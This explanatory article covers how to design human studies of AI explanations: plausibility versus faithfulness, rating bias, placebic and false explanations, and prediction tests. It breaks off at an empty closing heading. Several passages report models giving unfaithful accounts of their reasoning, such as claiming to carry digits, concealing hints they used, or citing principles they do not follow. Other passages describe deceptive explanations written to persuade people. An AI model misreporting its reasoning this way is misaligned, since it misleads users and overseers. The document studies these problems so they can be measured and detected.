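# How to design human studies that judge AI explanations

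## What can a human study tell us about an AI explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most current systems are neural networks, which are large assemblies of simple computing units. Training on data sets the strengths of the billions of connections between these units, and not even the developers can tell from those numbers why a system gave a particular answer. An explanation is something a person can read or look at that is meant to give the reason. Researchers often test explanations by showing them to people and recording what those people say or do. How much researchers can learn from such a study depends on the task they set and on what they themselves know about the system.

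### Three kinds of explanation

A highlight marks the parts of an input that mattered to the output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses an invented film review whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. A system that sorts reviews into positive and negative labels this one negative, and the highlight marks the word "disappointed". For images, the usual equivalent is a heat map, which colours the regions that mattered most to the output.

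Other explanations describe a part of the system, such as a neuron, which is one computing unit, or a learned feature, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons that researchers extract with a further algorithm. A person or another model names a feature by looking through the inputs on which it is most active and noting what they have in common (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a feature they labelled "Texas" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic. It became active when the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A label like this may describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to, and the error can go unnoticed until the label fails on new data.

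The AI explanation that most users see is a language model's written account of how it reached its answer. For example, when a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

### Convincing and correct

That last account is false. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside the network and found two parallel paths, one that roughly estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit exactly. Their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, suggests that the written account differs from the computation because the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic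 without such a guide. Anyone who learned addition at school would still accept the written account without question.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the two terms researchers still use for this gap. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what made the system behave as it did. The explanation about carrying the 1 is highly plausible but unfaithful. Faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of the process. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. A related property, simulatability, is how well a person can predict the system's outputs, here with the help of an explanation.

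Psychologists call each of these a construct, meaning a property that a study sets out to measure. Validity is the degree to which scores reflect the intended construct. Reliability is the degree to which scores would repeat with other raters, on other occasions or with other items. An item is one thing to judge, such as one input with its explanation. Suppose that two hundred people give the carrying account an average of 6 out of 7, and two hundred others do the same a month later. The score is reliable and probably valid as a measure of plausibility, but it has no validity as a measure of faithfulness.

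Automated measurement has the same problem. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from what the study measured, which was whether certain keywords appeared in a model's text. This distinction matters because, in a companion study, changing only the classifier shifted measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

### What is in a score

A simple equation shows why recruiting more people does not cure an invalid measure. Let X be the score that one participant gives to one explanation:

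X = Q + B + E

Q is the explanation's true quality on the construct of interest. B is systematic bias, a shared error that pushes participants' scores for this explanation in the same direction. E is random error, which varies between participants and averages zero. The mean score of n participants is then Q + B plus the mean of their values of E. If those random errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, their mean has standard deviation σ/√n, which shrinks as n grows, while B stays the same. The expected squared difference between the mean score and Q is B² + σ²/n, so increasing n cannot reduce it below B².

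Suppose a false explanation deserves 2 on a seven-point scale, but it is written so smoothly that readers add 2 points, with individual scores scattering by 1.5. The mean score from nine participants will be about 4, give or take 0.5. With 225 participants, it will still be about 4, give or take 0.1. The larger study estimates the wrong number more precisely, and its participants will also tend to agree with one another because they share the error.

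Two sources of B recur in research on explanations. The fluency effect is a rise in judged quality caused by how easily a text reads, and acquiescence is a tendency to agree or approve regardless of content. Acquiescence raises the scores of all explanations by roughly the same amount, so much of it cancels when a researcher compares two explanation methods, unless scores bunch at the top of the scale. A fluency effect remains in the comparison if one method produces more readable text. For yes-or-no judgements, researchers can describe a rater by two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the rater tells good items from bad ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the rater requires before saying yes. An acquiescent rater has a low criterion but may still have good sensitivity.

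Whether something counts as bias depends on the construct the study is meant to measure. If smooth prose raises a text's score, the increase belongs in Q when the researcher wants to know how convincing the text is, and in B when the researcher wants to know whether the text is true of the system.

### What participants do, and what would make them right

Most studies set one of four tasks.

| Task | What the participant does | What counts as a right answer |
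|---|---|---|
| Rate | Scores an explanation on a scale, for instance for clarity or accuracy | For clarity or persuasiveness, nothing beyond the participant's own opinion; for accuracy, a score that matches what the researchers already know about the system |
| Choose | Picks one of several explanations | The one that the researchers know to be closest to the system's actual process |
| Predict | Says what the system will output for a given input | The output that the system in fact produced |
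| Label inputs | Reads a description of a neuron or feature and marks the inputs that should activate it | The recorded activity of that neuron or feature |

A choosing task is a forced choice when the participant must pick exactly one option. In rating and choosing tasks, researchers can create a right answer by including a control explanation, which is one of known quality, such as a deliberately false account. Prediction tasks already have a right answer, but they can be spoiled by label leakage, where the explanation gives away the output that the participant has to predict.

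In one variant of labelling, participants mark the words that *they* think justify a decision, and researchers score the system's highlights by how much they overlap with the participants'. Unlike ordinary labelling, this measures plausibility, because the answer key is human opinion. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns against using such keys to test faithfulness, since they favour explanations that match what people believe a system should do.

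### Why the study must supply the check

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and hold that people cannot judge faithfulness at all by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. In the invented film review scenario, the word "Iran" tipped the system towards "negative", and replacing it with "Hawaii" flips the verdict. But the reader sees a negative verdict with "disappointed" highlighted, which is what a sensible system would show. Similarly, a heat map that merely traces the outlines of objects can look like a good explanation of an image classifier. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, repeats the warning that an observer may take edges that were already in the photograph as confirmation.

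Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is accurate either. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes an imaginary tool that highlights random content words when the system is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights showed how the system reached its answer.

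So the information has to come from the system itself, for example by running it again on a changed input. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Nothing in the wording of the first explanation is suspect, and only the second run shows that the model doesn't consistently follow the principle it cited.

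Researchers can also change features inside the network. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Šekrst and Geld value this kind of test because it could have failed. If the label had been wrong, the answer should not have changed as predicted.

A third approach is to plant a cause for the model's answer. Young gave exam questions with misleading hints to 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and collected 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. In 55.4 per cent of these cases, the working contained words related to the hint but the visible answer contained none. A person who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect a hint. A model can also choose that wrong answer without the hint, so anyone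 who uses this design should run each question both with and without it.

These checks measure a model's reasoning only indirectly, and each relies on some assumption. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that conclusions about faithfulness can therefore differ across tasks and models. A human study has the weaknesses of whichever check it uses to score participants' answers.

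### Is plausibility worth pursuing?

Because an explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both, some researchers want to drop plausibility as a standard. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) make the fullest case in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* The standard is common: they report that 68 of 181 papers from 2014 to 2020 that quantitatively tested a new explanation method used plausibility as a criterion.

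Jin and colleagues worry most about misleading explanations, which are plausible accounts of wrong outputs. If developers select explanation methods for plausibility, regardless of whether the system is right, they make its mistakes more persuasive as well as its correct outputs. The accompanying theorem assumes that a user either accepts the system's suggestion or decides alone, and accepts more readily when the explanation is plausible. If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, the pair's accuracy is in effect a weighted average of the user's and the system's separate accuracies. A person who is right 70 per cent of the time and a system that is right 80 per cent of the time therefore cannot exceed 80 per cent together. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that real users do more than accept or reject suggestions.

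Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 scans, first alone and then with an AI suggestion and a heat map. The surgeons scored from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The mean score was 6.45 when the surgeon's final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it did not. Jin and colleagues conclude that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept a suggestion, and the effect remained after they adjusted for how easy each scan was. But a surgeon who had already reached the AI's grade alone would be inclined both to rate the heat map highly and to agree with the AI in the end, so the gap probably overstates the explanation's influence.

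Jin and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that an explanation's plausibility score cannot indicate its faithfulness score, or vice versa, because for any given explanation the first depends on people and the second on the model. Across many explanations, the two scores can still rise and fall together, and they should when a system reasons much as people do. This relationship breaks down for the systems that most need explaining, which are those that work in odd ways. As *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out, a faithful explanation of such a system also looks odd, so it scores unfairly low on a plausibility test.

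Others reply that people must understand an explanation before it can help them. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users could not understand technical explanations, even algorithmically correct ones. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, keeps plausibility as a goal because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but add that a faithful one may be too technical or too remote from the user's task to support a decision.

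Much of this reply defends intelligibility, which *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats as a separate criterion. Jin and colleagues give an example that distinguishes it from plausibility. A heat map for a photograph of a bee highlights the flower beside it, and a viewer can't tell what this means. A caption saying that the system relied on the flower would make the explanation easy to understand, but the flower would still be a bad reason to identify a bee. Jin and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point, because a study can test understanding directly by asking participants what the system relied on, without asking whether they find the explanation convincing.

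Such a question has to be about the system, not only the text on the screen. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* examines systems that first select some words and then classify from those words alone, so the highlight shows exactly what the classifier received. The selecting part could still encode its verdict in the choice of highlights, for example by selecting commas for one class and full stops for the other. When Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate classifier only the positions of the highlights, it recovered one system's verdicts on a set of film-review sentences 62.8 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. This does not prove that the system used such a code, but a participant could repeat every highlighted word correctly and still have the wrong idea of how the system decided.

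## How do people rate explanations that are empty or false?

Researchers can measure how much of a score is bias by showing genuine explanations to one group of participants and empty or false ones to a control group, then comparing the scores. If the scores are equal, they don't indicate whether an explanation is true.

Experiments of this kind measure three things. Belief in the answer is how convinced a participant becomes that the system's output is right. Trust in the system is how reliable the participant thinks the system is, which researchers measure by asking or by watching whether the participant follows its advice. Judged quality is what the participant thinks of the explanation itself. These can differ. For example, someone may accept an answer because the explanation mentions a fact they remember, while still distrusting the system and finding the explanation poor. Most experiments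 measure belief or trust, so they give only indirect evidence of how people rate explanations.

### Empty reasons

The idea that people will accept any reason comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter asked 120 people at a university library photocopier for permission to use it first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which the paper calls "placebic". When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60 per cent agreed with no reason, 93 per cent with the empty reason and 94 per cent with the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, the figures were 24, 24 and 42 per cent, so the empty reason no longer helped when the favour was larger. Approving an explanation on a rating scale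 takes very little effort, which makes it more like the small favour.

The famous figures come from groups of 15 or 16 people. Fourteen of 15 people complied when given the empty reason, and 9 of 15 complied with the bare request. If the reason had made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. The result passed the usual 5 per cent threshold when Langer and colleagues combined the groups given either kind of reason and compared them with the bare-request group. One of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis.

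Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran two more photocopier studies, with 42 and 96 people, and neither reproduced the original result. People also complied less when the reason was selfish, such as not wanting to wait, than they did with the requests taken from the 1978 experiment, so they were evidently paying attention to the content of the reason. The original remains popular despite these findings. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counts 1,514 citations of it and lists recent ones that don't question the result.

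Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the design to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebic ones, such as a request for age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". On a five-point scale, the median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 with no explanation, 4 with placebic explanations and 5 with real ones. Real and placebic explanations both received a median of 4 when participants were asked whether the scope and content were just right. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four of ten people chose it in each group that saw explanations, and nobody did in the group without them.

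Eiband and colleagues had only ten people per group and ran no significance tests. The placebic text was also not entirely empty, because it included a promise that users would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The study still supports Eiband and colleagues' advice to compare a new explanation with a placebic one as well as with none. Otherwise a researcher cannot tell whether a gain comes from the content or from the mere presence of text.

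### Random highlights and trust

Highlighting random words is the equivalent of giving an empty reason. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) analysed data from 286 people who sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then sorted them again while seeing a classifier's verdicts. Each person saw one of three classifiers, which were right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time. The display highlighted the four most decisive words, four random words or nothing. To check that the two kinds of highlight differed in faithfulness, the researchers deleted all but the highlighted words and ran the classifiers again. The most accurate classifier gave the same verdict as it had from the full tweet 98 per cent of the time with the decisive words and 74 per cent with the random ones.

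Participants then filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire, with these mean scores:

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Participants' stated trust therefore differed between faithful and random highlights for the middling classifier but not for the best one. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to how a classifier works once they have seen it make several mistakes.

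Papenmeier and colleagues also counted how often participants gave up a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one. With the best classifier, this happened in 36 per cent of possible cases with faithful highlights, 17 per cent with random highlights and 6 per cent with none. Faithful highlights thus led to more errors than random ones, a difference that did not appear in the questionnaire answers. This is weak evidence, because the best classifier gave each participant only one chance to adopt a wrong answer, and they call the measure ambiguous and highly variable. With the middling classifier, which made three or four mistakes per set, the figures were 12, 13 and 11 per cent.

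Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found no sign that false explanations make people more likely to adopt an AI's answer. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, and then saw the guesses of a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half of them also read a bogus explanation that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Of the 40 people with explanations, 7 switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 without, a difference well within chance. The average switching rate was 8 per cent in both groups. The group with explanations had also guessed better before seeing any AI output (70 per cent correct against 63), so it had less reason to switch.

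Stated trust, by contrast, was higher with bogus explanations (median −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2) than without them (−0.55), though only 31 people answered. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. Nobody mentioned that some of them praised the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly couldn't hear. The explanations seem to have had little effect on people who had already committed to a guess, but this doesn't show that people recognized them as bogus.

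### False explanations and belief

Language models can argue fluently for almost any answer, so recent experiments have mostly tested whether such arguments change what people believe. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). The participants then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could revise their rating. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had written one honest and one deceptive explanation for each item.

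A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. About 70 per cent of the total shift came from the verdict, but without a verdict-only group, researchers would have attributed all of it to the explanation.

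The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones. Beliefs did change more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, but Danry and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison. Honest explanations also had less room to change beliefs, because someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

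The answer key is wrong for one of the paper's own examples. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The main results do not depend on this item, but a participant who knew about aircraft would have been marked wrong for a correct answer.

Newer models have a similar effect. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,000 ratings of 200 question-answer pairs from two sets of common-sense questions. Participants read a question, one possible answer, and an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both, all written by GPT-4o. They then rated the answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The study calls this rating "plausibility", meaning the plausibility of the answer, not of the explanation.

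Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one question set and 0.45 on the other, but lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers take a defence of something obvious as a hint that it is in doubt. Both changes made participants worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, shrinking the gap in ratings from 1.76 to 1.03 points on the first set and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the second.

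The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with other participants, so these changes may partly reflect differences between the two groups. Palta and colleagues collected the ratings with supporting and opposing arguments themselves, so comparing those two avoids this problem. Wrong answers scored 0.96 and 0.90 points higher with a supporting argument than with an opposing one. This is a large effect on a five-point scale, especially for questions that ordinary people can answer as well as experts.

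### Seeing through the explanation and following it anyway

An experiment that measures only belief can miss what people think of the explanation. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) measured both. Three hundred people rated ten health statements, read advice from a supposed AI fact-checker, and rated the statements again. The advice was wrong for half of the statements. One group saw only a verdict, one also saw a plausible explanation by ChatGPT, and one saw a deliberately bad explanation, which might be vague or about cats when the statement was about humans.

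Averaged over the ten statements, 58 per cent of participants moved towards a verdict with no explanation, 60 per cent towards one with a bad explanation and 69 per cent towards one with a plausible explanation. No group rated the statements twice without advice, so the study can't show how much people's ratings would have shifted anyway. Comparing the groups still shows that about as many people moved with a bad explanation as with none, and roughly ten percentage points more moved with a plausible one.

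Among people who read bad explanations, 42 per cent complained about the quality of the advice, but between 41 and 79 per cent moved towards the advice on each statement. Across participants, stated trust had a correlation of about 0.7 with judged quality, but was only weakly to moderately related to how far people changed their minds. Sergeeva and colleagues conclude that stated trust is a poor stand-in for opinion change. Opinion change is just as poor a stand-in for judged quality, since a researcher who measured only beliefs would have missed that many readers found the explanations bad.

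### Does better writing raise the score?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of fluency, because the explanations differed in what they said as well as in how they read. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw its explanation, in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. The three versions were similar in length and reading difficulty.

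The wording did not significantly affect how often people were right. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but more persuasive wording did not increase reliance further, and reliance seemed to drop with the extremely persuasive version. In an exploratory analysis, much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive version.

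So the presence of an explanation mattered more than its rhetoric, at least for behaviour. This doesn't establish whether fluency matters. GPT-4o wrote each version separately and may have given different reasons, and the extreme version used exaggerated and manipulative language, which is different from fluent prose. Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, which gave them reason to discount the rhetoric. Finally, their decisions to follow the AI don't show how they would have rated its explanations.

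A direct test would cross content with wording. For each output, the researcher writes one faithful and one false explanation, then edits each into a smooth and a clumsy version that make the same claims at about the same length. If m stands for the mean rating of a version, then:

Wording effect = ½ × [m(true, smooth) − m(true, clumsy) + m(false, smooth) − m(false, clumsy)]

Content effect = ½ × [m(true, smooth) − m(false, smooth) + m(true, clumsy) − m(false, clumsy)]

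Suppose true explanations score 5.5 when worded smoothly and 4.0 when worded clumsily, and false ones score 5.0 and 3.5. Wording then changes the rating by 1.5 points, three times as much as the 0.5-point change from truth. The same design works for stated confidence, using hedged and unhedged versions. Length is harder to isolate, since extra sentences usually bring extra claims. Asking a language model for a "more persuasive" version is risky because such prompts tend to change the length as well, as Marusich and colleagues note from earlier work.

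### When people notice

People do mark down explanations that look wrong. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed participants 40 photographs that a simulated system had labelled as cats or dogs. Some participants saw boxes around telling features such as eyes and ears, and others saw boxes around the background or nondescript patches of fur. The second group significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, although the researchers had fixed the number of mistakes in advance.

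This is a reaction to implausibility rather than falsehood, because the system was simulated and neither set of boxes was true of it. The complaints about cats in the health study have the same limitation, since a reader can see that the explanation is off topic without knowing anything about the system. Faulty logic can also make an explanation less convincing. In the study by Danry and colleagues, deceptive explanations of false headlines left belief 0.35 points lower when they did not logically support the verdict than when they did.

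Whether people accept a well-made false explanation depends largely on what they already know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first discussion, about a question the student felt confident on, a model that disagreed with the student persuaded them 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. On the last question, which the student had been unsure about, the model was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

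Feedback also helps people resist a model that has been wrong before. In an experiment with 420 students, the model argued against an answer that the student had got right with about 95 per cent confidence. Among students who had been told the correct answer after each earlier discussion, the model persuaded 67 per cent if it had always been right and 21 per cent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Discussion made the false claim much more persuasive. Over all conditions, it succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when students saw only a bare statement of the wrong answer.

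Students' ratings of the model did not always match their behaviour. In an earlier experiment without feedback, they adopted the final answer of an always-right model 90 per cent of the time and that of an always-wrong model 89 per cent of the time. But they rated the always-wrong model as wrong more often, at 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale. The questionnaire showed a difference that behaviour did not, whereas Papenmeier and colleagues found the reverse with their best classifier. Researchers therefore cannot rely on one measure to infer the other.

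The students in these experiments judged answers to questions about physics, probability and logic, subjects they knew something about. People who judge explanations of what happened inside a neural network usually have no such knowledge, and they get no feedback unless the researchers provide it. The false explanations used as controls in such a study should therefore look right. If they are all absurd, participants can reject every one and still be unable to recognise the kind of false explanation a language model would write.

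## Can people predict the AI system better after reading its explanation?

If an explanation tells readers something true about how a system decides, they should predict the system's outputs more accurately with the explanation than without it, whether or not they like the explanation. A prediction test measures this difference in accuracy. How well the test works depends largely on which inputs the researcher asks about and how much participants could have predicted without the explanation.

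### Forward and counterfactual tests

In forward simulation, participants study examples of a system's behaviour and then predict its outputs for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output and predict the output for an edited version of that input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests on two small neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

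Their forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with the correct label and the system's output but no explanation.
2. Without looking back at the examples, they predicted the system's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The estimated effect of the explanations is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2.

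In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the system's outputs on edited inputs in two rounds, and saw explanations of its original outputs only in the second. For example, the system had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and participants predicted its classification of "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". One explanation listed "funny" and "moment" as positive words. Both words remain in the edited sentence, so a reader could infer that the classification would stay positive, which it did. With this explanation or one from another method, 5 of 6 predictions were right, up from 3 of 6 in the first round.

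The forward test relies more on memory, and some participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned. The counterfactual test measures only whether participants can apply an explanation in front of them.

### Why the test needs four controls

Hase and Bansal tested people on inputs other than the explained ones, because an explanation can reveal the output it explains. LIME, one of the methods, lists the features that most influenced an output, gives each a weight, and shows the probability that the system assigned to its answer.

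Studies need a baseline without explanations because people can learn a lot from examples alone. Before seeing any explanation, participants predicted 63 per cent of outputs correctly for film reviews and 71 per cent for census records. Researchers who measured accuracy only after showing the explanations would have credited all of this accuracy to them.

**Balance between right and wrong outputs.** The two systems were right 81 and 83 per cent of the time, so on a random sample of inputs, a participant who knew the correct labels could predict the output about that often by always choosing the correct label, without knowing how the system worked. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, which reduces the expected score of this strategy to 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, they also made half of the edits change the output, so that always answering "same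 as before" would score 50 per cent.

**Compulsory predictions.** Some explanations apply to very few inputs. The Anchor method gives a rule under which the system nearly always produces the same output. For a sentence that began "A bittersweet film", the rule was that the word "bittersweet" was present. The edited version of the sentence said "teary" instead, so the rule did not apply. Suppose a participant can apply such rules to only 4 of 32 items and gets those right. If skipping is allowed, the score is 100 per cent. If the participant has to guess the other 28 and gets half of them right, the score is about 56 per cent, which better reflects how little the rules reveal.

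### Small gains and wide intervals

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and trained them for the task. After exclusions and some repeat sessions, they had 2,166 responses from 39 tests. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of a 95 per cent confidence interval. The two data set columns and the two test type columns cover the same responses, grouped differently.

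| Explanation method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: weighted features | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor: a rule | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype: a similar known case | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary: edits that flip the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
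| Composite: all four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce one such result on average even if no method worked, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. But the intervals are too wide to show that the other methods are useless. For film reviews, the composite explanations could have done anything from lowering accuracy by 7 points to raising it by 15.

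### Did ratings identify the useful explanations?

Participants also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". The composite explanations were among the highest rated for both data sets but did not clearly improve accuracy. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal checked whether people predicted better when they had rated an explanation more highly. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for census records.

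A study of this size could reliably detect only a strong link between ratings and accuracy. Each interval extends about 4 points either side of its centre, which implies a standard error of about 2. The study would have had an 80 per cent chance of a significant result only if the true effect were at least 2.8 standard errors, or nearly 6 percentage points of accuracy for each point of rating. Accuracy would then be roughly 23 points higher with an explanation rated 6 than with one rated 2. A link half as strong would still make ratings useful, but the study would have had only about a 30 per cent chance of finding it, and finding it reliably would take about four times as much data. Hase and Bansal say that they have not shown that there is no link.

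### When the explanation gives away the answer

It is difficult to test a written explanation on the same output that it explains, because written explanations tend to name the answer. For example, one model had to say what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. It explained that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". After reading that, a reader can pick "exhaustion" from the options without learning how the model chose it.

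Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that even explanations written by people leak the answer about 85 per cent of the time on one data set and 97 per cent on another. They don't consider leakage a fault in itself. They want to know whether the rest of the explanation helps, and their score isolates this using three predictions of each output. The simulator, meaning the person or model that does the predicting, can be right (1) or wrong (0) in each case:

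- a: the prediction from the input and the explanation together
- b: the prediction from the input alone
- k: the prediction from the explanation alone

The difference a − b removes credit for outputs that the simulator could have guessed anyway. It still includes any benefit from leakage, so Hase and colleagues treat an explanation as leaking when k = 1 and average the differences separately for leaking and non-leaking items:

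LAS₁ = mean of (a − b) over items with k = 1

LAS₀ = mean of (a − b) over items with k = 0

LAS = ½ × (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

The two groups count equally, because otherwise the leaking items, which are usually far more numerous, would dominate. Here is the calculation for eight invented items:

| Item | Explanation alone (k) | Input alone (b) | Both (a) | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
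| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simulator gets 4 of 8 right without explanations and 6 with them, an apparent gain of 25 percentage points. But LAS₁ is 3/6 = 0.5 and LAS₀ is −1/2 = −0.5, so the adjusted score is 0. The explanations helped only where they gave away the answer, and with one of the other two, the simulator changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

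Equal weighting makes the score sensitive to single items in the smaller group. If the simulator had got item 7 right, the adjusted score would have risen from 0 to 0.25, while changing the result on one leaking item moves it by only about 0.08. When 97 per cent of explanations leak, the other 3 per cent of items determine half the score, so a study needs enough of them for a stable estimate. It also needs a different person for each of the three predictions about an item, because people who have read an explanation can't predict as if they hadn't.

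Hase and colleagues also collected 902 ratings of explanations from crowd workers on a five-point scale. The strongest predictor of a rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. Leaking was associated with a rating 0.21 points higher on one data set and 0.27 points higher on the other. Ratings had no clear relationship with how much the explanation improved the prediction of that item. The leakage effect is small, and part of it may be deserved, because an explanation that never states its conclusion can be hard to follow. Still, a researcher who relied on these ratings would have favoured explanations for repeating the answer.

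### Testing written explanations with follow-up questions

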